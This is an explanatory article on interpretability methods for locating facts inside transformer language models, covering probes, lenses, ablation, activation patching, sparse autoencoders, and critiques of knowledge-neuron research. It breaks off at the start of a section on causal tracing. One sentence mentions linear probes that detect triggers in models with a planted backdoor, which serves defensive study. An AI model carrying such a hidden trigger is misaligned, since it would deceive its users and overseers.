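# Where knowledge and abilities sit inside transformer language models

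## The parts of a transformer and the ways of testing what each part does

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most current models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Engineers don't choose where in the stack a fact or skill ends up, but researchers have reported that one fact depends on a handful of neurons, that an attention head continues repeated text, and that layers near the two ends of the stack handle particular languages. These are localisation claims, which hold that a fact or an ability depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. They come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal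 computations and intervening on them.

How far to believe a localisation claim depends on the test behind it, and some tests are much stronger than others. The field's vocabulary also makes claims harder to judge. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use even basic terms such as "feature" inconsistently, so papers with the same label can support quite different conclusions.

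*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives "The capital of Ireland is" as an example of a query for BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks. GPT and Llama models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and would predict what comes after "is".

### From text to prediction

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose it makes five here, one per word. The model then replaces each token with a vector from a table, the embedding, and in some models adds a second vector for the token's position. The vectors keep the same length $d$ through every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a Llama-type model with 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096.

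From here on the model keeps one running vector at each of the five positions, the residual stream. Every layer holds a set of attention heads and one MLP block (many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network). Each of these parts computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_r \mathrm{head}_{\ell,r} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $r$ runs over the heads of that layer. In most models the MLP block works on the stream after the heads have added to it, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that in GPT-J the heads and the MLP block run in parallel. Either way, the last vector is the embedding plus everything the parts have added. A part can cancel what is already in the stream only by adding the opposite vector. This view goes back to *A Mathematical Framework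 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and most of the localisation literature on decoder-only models relies on it.

Only the heads move information between positions. The MLP block processes each position separately, and a mask stops every head from reading later positions. So the vector at "capital" cannot contain anything about "Ireland", which comes later. Only the vector at "is" has access to the whole prompt, and the model makes its prediction from that vector. A head must therefore move any information the model uses about Ireland from the fourth position to the fifth.

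At the top of the model, the unembedding turns the final vector at "is" into scores. Each token $w$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_w$, and its score, or logit, is the dot product $u_w \cdot h_L$. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because $h_L$ is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head and every MLP block. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses one of these terms, the dot product of a head's output with the vector for "Dublin", to measure the head's direct effect on that answer. This description leaves out normalisation, which real models apply to the stream before each part and before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues treat normalisation, for a fixed input, as a rescaling of all the contributions. Each logit is then still a sum, but contributions from two different prompts are not on quite the same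 scale.

### Inside a head and an MLP block

A head does two jobs, and its formula separates them. At position $t$ it adds

$$\mathrm{head}(t)=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,h_s, \qquad A_{t,s}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{h_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,h_s}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

The weight $A_{t,s}$ is how much position $t$ draws on position $s$, and the weights for a given $t$ add up to 1. The QK matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ (for query and key) determines these weights by scoring how well the contents of each pair of positions match. The OV matrix $W_O W_V$ (for output and value) determines what the head copies from the positions it gives weight to. On the Ireland prompt, a useful head would have a QK matrix that gives "is" a high weight on "Ireland" and an OV matrix that turns the vector at "Ireland" into something that favours "Dublin". A head can do either without the other. Attention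 weights show only the effect of the QK matrix, so a head with all its weight on "Ireland" may still add nothing to the answer.

The number $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is much smaller than $d$. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as $d$ divided by the number of heads, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, each head works in 128 dimensions. Two heads in the same layer can therefore use parts of the stream that barely overlap, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also notes.

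In very small models, researchers can work out what an attention head does directly from its weights. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) multiplies the QK matrix by the embedding on both sides, which gives a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a second table of the tokens whose logits the head raises when it attends to a given token. These tables are less informative in a deep model, because a head in layer 20 receives token embeddings that the previous nineteen layers have modified.

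The formula for an MLP block in the original design is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot h+b_{1,i})\,v_i+b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The second form is the one to keep in mind. Each term of the sum is a neuron. It has an input vector $k_i$, which picks out a pattern in the stream, and an output vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Dai and colleagues liken the two to the keys and values of a memory: the pattern "Ireland, capital" goes in, a push towards "Dublin" comes out. Whether real neurons are as tidy as that is an empirical matter. There are plenty of them to search, 3,072 in each of the 12 blocks of the BERT model they used, or 36,864 in all. Newer models such as Llama 3 have a gated MLP with a more complicated activation, but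 *Weight Patching* (2026) shows that a neuron there still adds its activation times a fixed output vector.

### Two parts and one answer

In a hypothetical example, a model chooses between "Dublin" and "Paris", and only two parts affect the choice: a head that adds 2.0 to Dublin's lead in logits and an MLP block that adds 1.0. These contributions sum to a lead of 3.0. With only two candidates, the softmax gives Dublin a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{lead}})$.

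| Parts present | Dublin's lead | Probability of Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Head and MLP block | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Head only | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| MLP block only | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.50 |

Unlike the contributions to the logit lead, the drops in probability do not add up. Removing the head lowers the probability by 0.22 and removing the MLP block lowers it by 0.07, but removing both lowers it by 0.45. The MLP block supplies a third of the logit lead, yet it appears to do almost nothing when its effect is measured in probability. A paper's choice of measure can therefore determine which parts appear important.

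The table also assumes that the MLP block adds its 1.0 whatever the head does. This will often be false, because the block works on a stream that already contains the head's output. If the block can add its 1.0 only after the head has brought over the information about Ireland, removing the head removes both contributions and the probability drops to 0.50. The head's direct effect is still 2.0, but its total effect is 3.0. Zheng and colleagues distinguish direct, indirect and total effects for this reason. Path patching, a refinement of activation patching, can separate these effects by changing what one part receives from another and leaving the rest of the computation alone.

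### Reading a state: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. They might collect the vectors at "is" for a few hundred countries and train a linear classifier to distinguish European countries from the rest. If it succeeds on countries outside its training set, the vectors contain information about the continent, or at least about something correlated with it.

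Later layers may never use the continent, even if a probe can read it; it may be left over from earlier processing. A probe with enough capacity can also learn to compute the property on its own. Barez and colleagues cite a result showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any mechanism the researcher chooses. The usual precaution is a control task, in which one trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference means that the probe's own capacity may explain its success. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the property might be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

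None of this has to matter for detection. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly in models with a planted backdoor, and such a monitor can work even if nobody knows the mechanism. Localisation requires a further test. Amnesic probing takes the probe's direction $w$, removes it from the state by computing $h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}w$, and measures how the output changes. A clear drop in performance suggests that the model used the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model did not use it, because a second copy may remain elsewhere.

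The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. On the Ireland prompt, one might see a jumble in the early layers, names of cities halfway up and "Dublin" near the top. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) justifies the method on the grounds that it has given interpretable results. That is a rather weak defence, since a readable list can still be a wrong account of what the layer is doing. The unembedding fits the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same information in directions that it does not pick up. The model may therefore already have the answer at layer 10 even if "Dublin" is missing from the list there.

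The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a learned translation for each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. A 2026 variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the final stream. Barez and colleagues report that its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and noisy in earlier layers. Like probes, all the lenses by themselves show only what can be extracted from a state, and the model may compute its answer from something else.

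### Changing a state: attribution, ablation and patching

Attribution estimates how much each part contributes, usually from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a part's value changes slightly. It is faster than testing each connection directly, which takes a separate run for each one. Barez and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for one common method to score every connection in the model. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. In the Dublin example, the slope of the probability at a lead of 3.0 is about 0.045, so the gradient predicts that removing the head's 2.0 will lower the probability by 0.09. The actual drop is 0.22. The curve is flat near certainty, so when several parts together make the model certain, each looks unimportant. Dai and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, which add up the slopes as a neuron's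 activation rises from zero to its actual value. Attribution is best for identifying parts that may matter, which an intervention should then confirm.

Ablation, the most direct intervention, removes a part's contribution to see what changes. It has three common forms, which test different things. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. This is simple, but the later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing information about Ireland. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over many prompts. This keeps whatever the part does on every prompt, such as a general push towards city names, and removes only what is specific to this one. Resampled ablation substitutes the part's output on another prompt, such as "The capital of France is".

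Zero ablation and resampling can give very different results. Suppose that on the France prompt everything is mirrored, so that the head adds 2.0 to Paris's lead and the MLP block adds 1.0. Zero ablation of the head lowers Dublin's probability from 0.95 to 0.73. Replacing the head's output with its output from the France prompt makes the lead $-2.0 + 1.0 = -1.0$, and Dublin's probability falls to 0.27. The model now gives the wrong answer, because resampling replaces the head's evidence for Dublin with evidence for Paris, while zero ablation only removes it. The "effect of ablating" a head may therefore refer to different measurements in different papers. A small effect is also ambiguous because other parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss, a behaviour known as self-repair.

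Activation patching is the general form of resampling, and it can copy states in either direction between two runs. The researcher runs the model on the Ireland prompt and saves its internal states, runs it on the France prompt, and then runs the France prompt again with one state copied in from the Ireland run. Copying the head's output gives Dublin a lead of $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$, and the model answers the France prompt with "Dublin" at a probability of 0.73. A common score divides the change in Dublin's lead by the gap between the first two runs. Here the lead rises from $-3.0$ to 1.0, out of a gap of 6.0, so the head recovers 0.67 of the difference.

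This is good causal evidence, but only about what differs between the two prompts. Because both prompts are about capitals, the parts that detect this produce the same output in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. Patching between "The capital of Ireland is" and "The currency of Ireland is" would identify a different set of parts, without contradicting the first result. The recovery score is also unreliable when the two runs hardly differ, because the divisor is then close to zero, and it can go above 1 or below 0.

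### Units that do several jobs

All of these tests require a choice of unit to work on. The single neuron is a natural candidate because the nonlinear function inside an MLP block acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no similarly special coordinates. One could rotate all of them, adjust the weights to match and get essentially the same model, so there is no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

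Even in MLP blocks, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things and influence the output in each case. A neuron that helps recall "Dublin" as Ireland's capital may also be active on sports results and closing brackets. Ablating it damages the model's performance on all three, but a researcher who tests only capitals will miss the other two effects.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models hold far more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a direction in the state that stands for some concept. If all features had to be perpendicular to each other, a stream of 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 of them. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular allow many more, but they interfere with each other. For example, if three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a value of 1 on one of them produces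 a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. If only one feature is present at a time, a threshold at zero removes these false readings. If two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The packing therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

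Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features. They are small networks that researchers train to rewrite a state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx \hat h = Dz,\qquad \text{minimising } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and the entries of $z$ give the amount of each one present. The second term penalises large values in $z$ and in practice makes most of its entries zero. The dictionary commonly has several times $d$ directions. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Ireland" or "capital cities".

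The main argument for the method is that the features are often much easier to label than neurons. There are several reasons to doubt how much the labels reveal about the model. Training with a different random seed can give a different dictionary, a narrow feature can take over some of the cases that a broader one should cover, and the rewritten state leaves out some of the original. Autoencoders of this kind also find interpretable features in networks with no superposition. An "Ireland" feature is therefore about as strong as evidence as a successful probe until someone ablates or amplifies it and observes the effect on the output.

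### Five findings that are easy to confuse

A paper's claim that "Dublin" is located in a certain head may mean that the answer can be read from the head's output, that the head influences the prediction, that the prediction needs the head, that the head is enough for the prediction, or that editing the head changes the answer. The only safe inference from one of these to another is that if the prediction needs a part, that part influences it.

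A probe can read information from the residual stream that the model does not use. A head can also matter a great deal to the answer even when a probe finds no trace of "Dublin" in its output, because the head carries only "Ireland" and a later MLP block supplies the capital.

Need and sufficiency are the pair that people confuse most often. Barez and colleagues score need as the share of performance that disappears when one replaces the part, and sufficiency as the share that survives when one replaces everything else. In the Dublin example, the head's score for need is 0.23 in probabilities and 0.67 in logits. Its score for sufficiency is 0.92 in probabilities, but keeping no parts at all would already score 0.52, because guessing between the answer and a single rival gives 0.50 out of 0.95. Comparing the part with random parts of the same size, as Barez and colleagues recommend, guards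 against reading too much into a high score. If two heads each carry enough to produce the answer alone, each is sufficient and the model needs neither. Conversely, the model needs its embedding for every prompt, but that doesn't mean the embedding stores the capital of Ireland. A claim of need should therefore come with evidence of specificity, which means that removing the part harms this behaviour far more than others. Real sets of parts seldom pass every test. By the survey's estimate, a circuit (a set of connected parts that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

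Editing is the test with the most practical interest, but it is perhaps the weakest evidence of location. Dai and colleagues treated it as a separate step. They found neurons by attribution, checked them by setting their activations to zero and by doubling them, and only then changed the weights to see whether the fact would change. Barez and colleagues warn that even a part with a confirmed causal role may be a poor place to intervene. An edit can also change a model's answers at a place that doesn't store the relevant knowledge. For example, one could lengthen the unembedding vector for "Dublin" until the model names Dublin as the capital of France, Japan and Peru, although that vector holds no information about which country has which capital.

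## Knowledge neurons: single facts traced to a few neurons in BERT

The idea that a few neurons can hold a fact grew out of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), a study of what MLP blocks respond to. These blocks contain about two-thirds of the weights in each transformer layer, but most early research concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron as a key-value entry in a memory and examined what the entries contained.

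### MLP blocks as key-value memories

The researchers used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and picked ten neurons per layer at random. For each of these 160 neurons, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. One neuron in the first layer, for example, was most active on text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, more of the patterns concerned meaning, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

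Three out of 25 is a lenient standard, and only one person annotated each neuron. In a second test, which did not depend on the annotators, Geva and colleagues took 1,600 neurons and deleted the last token from the texts that activated them most. This changed the activation less in the upper layers, which fits the claim that upper neurons respond less to the exact final word.

For the values, they applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector and compared the top token with the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in the layers above. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the relation is real, but the top token was a different word for the great majority of neurons.

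A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of their combined output was not the top token of any one of them. When a single neuron did agree with the layer, the word was often a common one such as "the" or "of". These results count against finding a word like "Dublin" in one neuron. Geva and colleagues also did no ablations, and the patterns they describe are phrases and topics more than facts. The key-value description is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the block.

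### How the attribution method works

Dai and colleagues studied facts rather than patterns, using triples such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation. They dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. BERT reads in both directions, so the blank for the answer can be anywhere in the prompt. The method examines only the neurons at the blank's position.

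Let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the right answer on prompt $x$ when the researcher sets one neuron to the value $v$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, its score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=\bar w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is the integrated-gradients formula. Because only the one neuron moves, the integral has a simple value:

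$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i)=P_x(\bar w_i)-P_x(0)$$

As Dai and colleagues define it, a neuron's score equals the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. They approximate the integral in this definition with 20 steps, but running the model twice, once with the neuron intact and once with it set to zero, would give the exact value.

Gradients are worthwhile if one scales all the neurons in a layer together, because a single backward pass then gives the slope for each neuron. But scaling them together produces a different score. Suppose two neurons in the same layer raise Dublin's lead over Paris, A by 4.0 and B by 1.0, and nothing else affects the choice.

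| Neuron | Adds to Dublin's lead | Score when scaled alone | Score when the layer is scaled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Scaling B alone gives it almost no score, because A already makes the model nearly certain. Scaling both together divides the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.50 between them in proportion to what each adds. The method's first filter keeps neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score on the prompt. B fails this test when each neuron is scaled alone, with 4% of A's score, and passes when both are scaled together, with 25%.

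The reported running time, 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, suggests that Dai and colleagues used the second version, which scales all the neurons in a layer together. With 20 steps per prompt, that takes 2,160 gradient computations per fact. Scaling each of the 36,864 neurons separately would take 6.6 million, or about half a million per second, which is far beyond the V100 graphics cards they used. If they did scale whole layers, the published scores are not exactly the effects of removing single neurons.

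The second filter keeps only neurons that pass the first filter on a large enough share of a fact's paraphrased prompts. A neuron that responds to a prompt's wording, rather than to the fact, should fail the first filter when the wording changes. The required share starts at 70%, and for each relation Dai and colleagues adjust it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

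The finding of only a handful of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of the procedure. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the search on BERT and also counted neurons with the share left at 70%. The average number per fact then ranged from 0.17 to 29, depending on the relation.

### What the neurons do in BERT

Dai and colleagues compared their knowledge neurons with a baseline set, chosen the same way but scored by activation alone. They then zeroed ("suppressed") or doubled each set's activations.

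| | Attribution | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when suppressed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Most of the neurons were in the topmost layers. The changes in probability are relative, so a 29% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43. BERT would often still give the right answer without these neurons, so they do not contain all of the model's information about the fact.

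The suppression result is also less independent than it looks, because the method selects neurons for their effect on the answer's probability and then measures that same effect. The baseline neurons were not selected this way, so a large gap between the two sets is expected. In a 2021 online discussion of an earlier version of the paper by Dai and colleagues, a commenter named Paul made the related argument that searching directly for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would probably work at least as well as attribution. He also thought the doubling result slightly weakened the case for retrieval, since any neuron with a large gradient would produce it.

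The overlap figures are better evidence. Two facts from different relations share almost no neurons, so attribution isn't just finding neurons that matter for every prompt. Two facts from the same relation share an average of 1.23 neurons out of about four, so some of the neurons probably have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text that had played no part in selecting them. They collected 210,217 web texts that mention both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mention only the first half and −0.018 on random prompts. The baseline neurons averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three. This test also has a weakness, because the blank replaced a random word in the texts with only the first half.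 A neuron that is active whenever a blank calls for a city name would therefore show the same difference without any connection to Ireland.

The individual examples raise a similar doubt. Among texts that name both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons for Dublin were highly active on a sentence that calls it "the capital and largest city" (5.77) and least active on one about enjoying a visit there (−0.30). Dai and colleagues interpret this as a response to the relation. Paul had pointed out that the most activating texts for an example in the earlier version contained the word "capital". If a neuron is chosen because it responds to a country, its capital and that word, Paul noted, it should be less active when one of the three is missing.

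An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, ran the method on a version of BERT that ignores capital letters and got similar results for suppression and doubling. Suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original study. The developer suspects that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact.

### Updating facts and erasing relations

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues rewrote the output vectors of its neurons. They first left out neurons that 10% or more of the facts in the relation shared, to limit the damage to those facts. For each remaining neuron they subtracted the embedding $t$ of the old answer and added eight times the embedding $t'$ of the new one:

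$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

They tried this on ten facts from each relation, each with a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. The model stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. When they made the same change to the same number of random neurons, the model stopped giving the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never gave the new one.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from having found the right neurons. Writing $8t'$ into the output of any active neuron should push the model towards the new answer, wherever that neuron sits, as Paul argued about the simpler edits in the earlier version. Random neurons are a weak control because many of them are close to inactive on a given prompt, so writing into their outputs has little effect. The highly active neurons of the baseline set would have been a fairer comparison.

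Dai and colleagues report that the edits did little harm to other predictions. They measured harm by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Edits to random neurons also raised perplexity, by 10.1 on other prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on the rest.

To erase a relation, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts. They did this for four relations that typically involve personal information.

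| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage falls mostly on the intended relation, which is good evidence of specificity, but "erasing" is too strong a word for it. Erasing the citizenship relation should leave BERT guessing among countries, and an increase in perplexity from 28 to 38 is far from that. If the perplexity covers only the blank, BERT gave the right citizenship a typical probability of about 3.6% before the operation and 2.6% after it. For places of birth and occupations, the starting perplexities are so high that there was little knowledge to erase.

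### Influencing a fact and storing it

All of these tests show that the neurons influence the answer. But for a neuron to store a fact, its weights would have to hold the association, here between Ireland and Dublin, so that the neuron supplies the answer when the rest of the model has only the question.

Other kinds of neurons can have the same influence. One might respond to any request for a capital and make all city names more likely. It would be active on sentences about capitals, and zeroing it would make "Dublin" less likely while doubling it would make "Dublin" more likely, yet it would hold nothing about Ireland. Another might respond to Ireland in general and make everything Irish more likely, like the entity cells that later work describes. A third might only strengthen a "Dublin" signal that earlier layers have already written into the residual stream. This third possibility is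 serious for neurons in the upper layers, because the model has done most of its processing by then.

The overlap figures count against the first kind as a full explanation, since most of a fact's neurons are not shared with other facts of the same relation. They don't count against the third, because a neuron that amplifies "Dublin" could be just as specific to this fact as one that stores it. Patching the neurons' activations from the Ireland prompt into the France prompt would be a more direct test. An amplifier for "Dublin" might still pass that test, so one would also have to check whether the answer is already in the residual stream before the neuron's layer.

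### The same method applied to grammar

Niu and colleagues questioned whether knowledge neurons are specific to facts by running the same search on grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". From 1,000 pairs they took 283 combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun, and placed each combination in 1,000 different sentences.

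One neuron in BERT's tenth layer qualified for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh layer, qualified for most combinations with "this" or "that" (93% and 75% according to the main text, 88% and 81% according to an appendix). Neither qualified for any combination of the opposite grammatical number. By the original method's standards, they are a plural neuron and a singular neuron.

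Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those" before plural nouns. It also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", while most singular determiners became more likely. The probability of "scattered" fell too, although English grammar allows it before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Plural nouns follow it more often. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

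To compare grammar with facts without relying on thresholds, they measured how similar the attribution scores are from one prompt to the next. They scale the list of scores for each of $n$ prompts to length 1, make the lists the columns of a matrix and take its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$:

$$R_1^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2-1}{n-1}$$

The result is 1 if all prompts give the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, the determiner tests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for ParaRel's factual relations. The neurons for determiners, a purely grammatical choice, were concentrated in the top layers, as were those for facts. Dai and colleagues had nevertheless seen the high position of their fact neurons as agreeing with earlier work that places meaning in higher layers than surface features.

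The intervention had little effect on BERT's choices. In four determiner tests, BERT preferred the right form in 97.1% to 100% of cases before the intervention, and this fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which the knowledge-neuron edit was applied to two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, and produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. When Niu and colleagues suppressed the neurons for subject-verb agreement in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the effect was weaker than in GPT-2, which they attribute to each neuron mattering less in a bigger model. They make similar criticisms of ROME, a later method that edits MLP weights in GPT models, and propose that MLP blocks hold "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge.

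The grammar experiment is a good argument against treating the neurons found for "Dublin" as evidence of a special store of facts, since the same search finds equally localised neurons for "these". MLP blocks could still store facts, because they could hold both kinds of information in the same way. The low number of overturned choices is also weaker evidence than it appears. BERT was nearly always right on these sentences to begin with, probably often by a wide margin, and a neuron can contribute a good deal to a choice without being able to reverse it. Whether a pattern of word associations counts as knowledge is also partly a matter of definition.

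### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *Darkness Visible*, which is that neurons with high attribution scores may have nothing to do with the particular fact. He examined the last of the 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. He singled out 27 of them, based on their behaviour on ordinary text, that he says control how the block responds without holding any content. Seven are active on roughly 80% to 90% of all tokens. The other 20 belong to a group that he associates with tokens that are hard for the model to predict, and five of these push the output towards words such as "the", "in" and "and".

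Balogh then computed integrated-gradients scores for this layer on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the 27, compared with 0.18 expected from a random draw. Balogh notes that this comparison overstates the result, because neurons with a large influence on everything will score highly on any prompt. It is more telling that the lists hardly changed from one fact to another. Eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers included Paris, Berlin, Jupiter and the chemical symbol Au.

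Four of those eight also appear in the grammar study, though neither paper mentions the overlap. In GPT-2's last layer, Niu and colleagues list neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and neuron 2173 for singular verbs. At least in this layer, attribution seems to find much the same neurons whether the task involves pronouns or capital cities.

Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell clearly on only one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that without this push, the answer that attention has already brought into the residual stream has more effect on the output.

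The direction of this effect is strange for the neurons that attribution ranked highest. Under the formula as Dai and colleagues wrote it, zeroing a single neuron with a positive score lowers the answer's probability. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could raise it only if they interacted strongly. The effect would be simpler to explain if the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, or if the scores came from scaling the whole layer together. A separate problem with the ablation is that zeroing neurons that are active on nearly every token also removes the constant part of their output, which mean ablation would have kept.

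Balogh also ran the patching test for storage, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. The patch did not make the model predict the first country's capital in any of the five pairs, and that capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 points. Five pairs are very few, and he treats the test as illustrative.

In a larger experiment, Balogh looked for facts in the other 3,040 or so neurons by adding up their contributions on 160 factual prompts and checking where the right answer ranked among all tokens. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts. "Second" came first after "300,000 km per", where few continuations make sense, but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd as the capital of France. He concludes that the last MLP block mostly strengthens or weakens candidates already in the stream, which is the amplifying role described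 above.

This is a single-author preprint about one layer of one small model, and the last layer is an unpromising place to look for stored facts. Balogh cites earlier work in which MLP blocks in the middle layers promote the right answer. He leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or, like those in GPT-2, only regulate the output. The two models differ on the point that matters most to his argument. The same few neurons recur across facts in GPT-2's last layer, while in BERT two facts from different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average. Repeating his patching test in BERT, with the neurons that passed the paraphrase filter and far more than five pairs, would be a more direct test than suppressing them again.

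## Causal tracing: factual recall in the middle layers of GPT models

The best-known evidence that GPT models recall facts in their middle layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied whole MLP blocks and whole residual stream states instead of single neurons, mostly in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They claimed that recall depends on the MLP blocks in a range of middle layers, and that changing one matrix in that range rewrites a fact. Later work supports much of the claim about recall, but it has weakened the evidence for a link between where a fact is stored and where it can be edited.

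### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this prompt and saves all its internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"), so that the embeddings no longer identify the subject. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher copies in one saved state at a chosen position and layer, and the model computes the rest from there.

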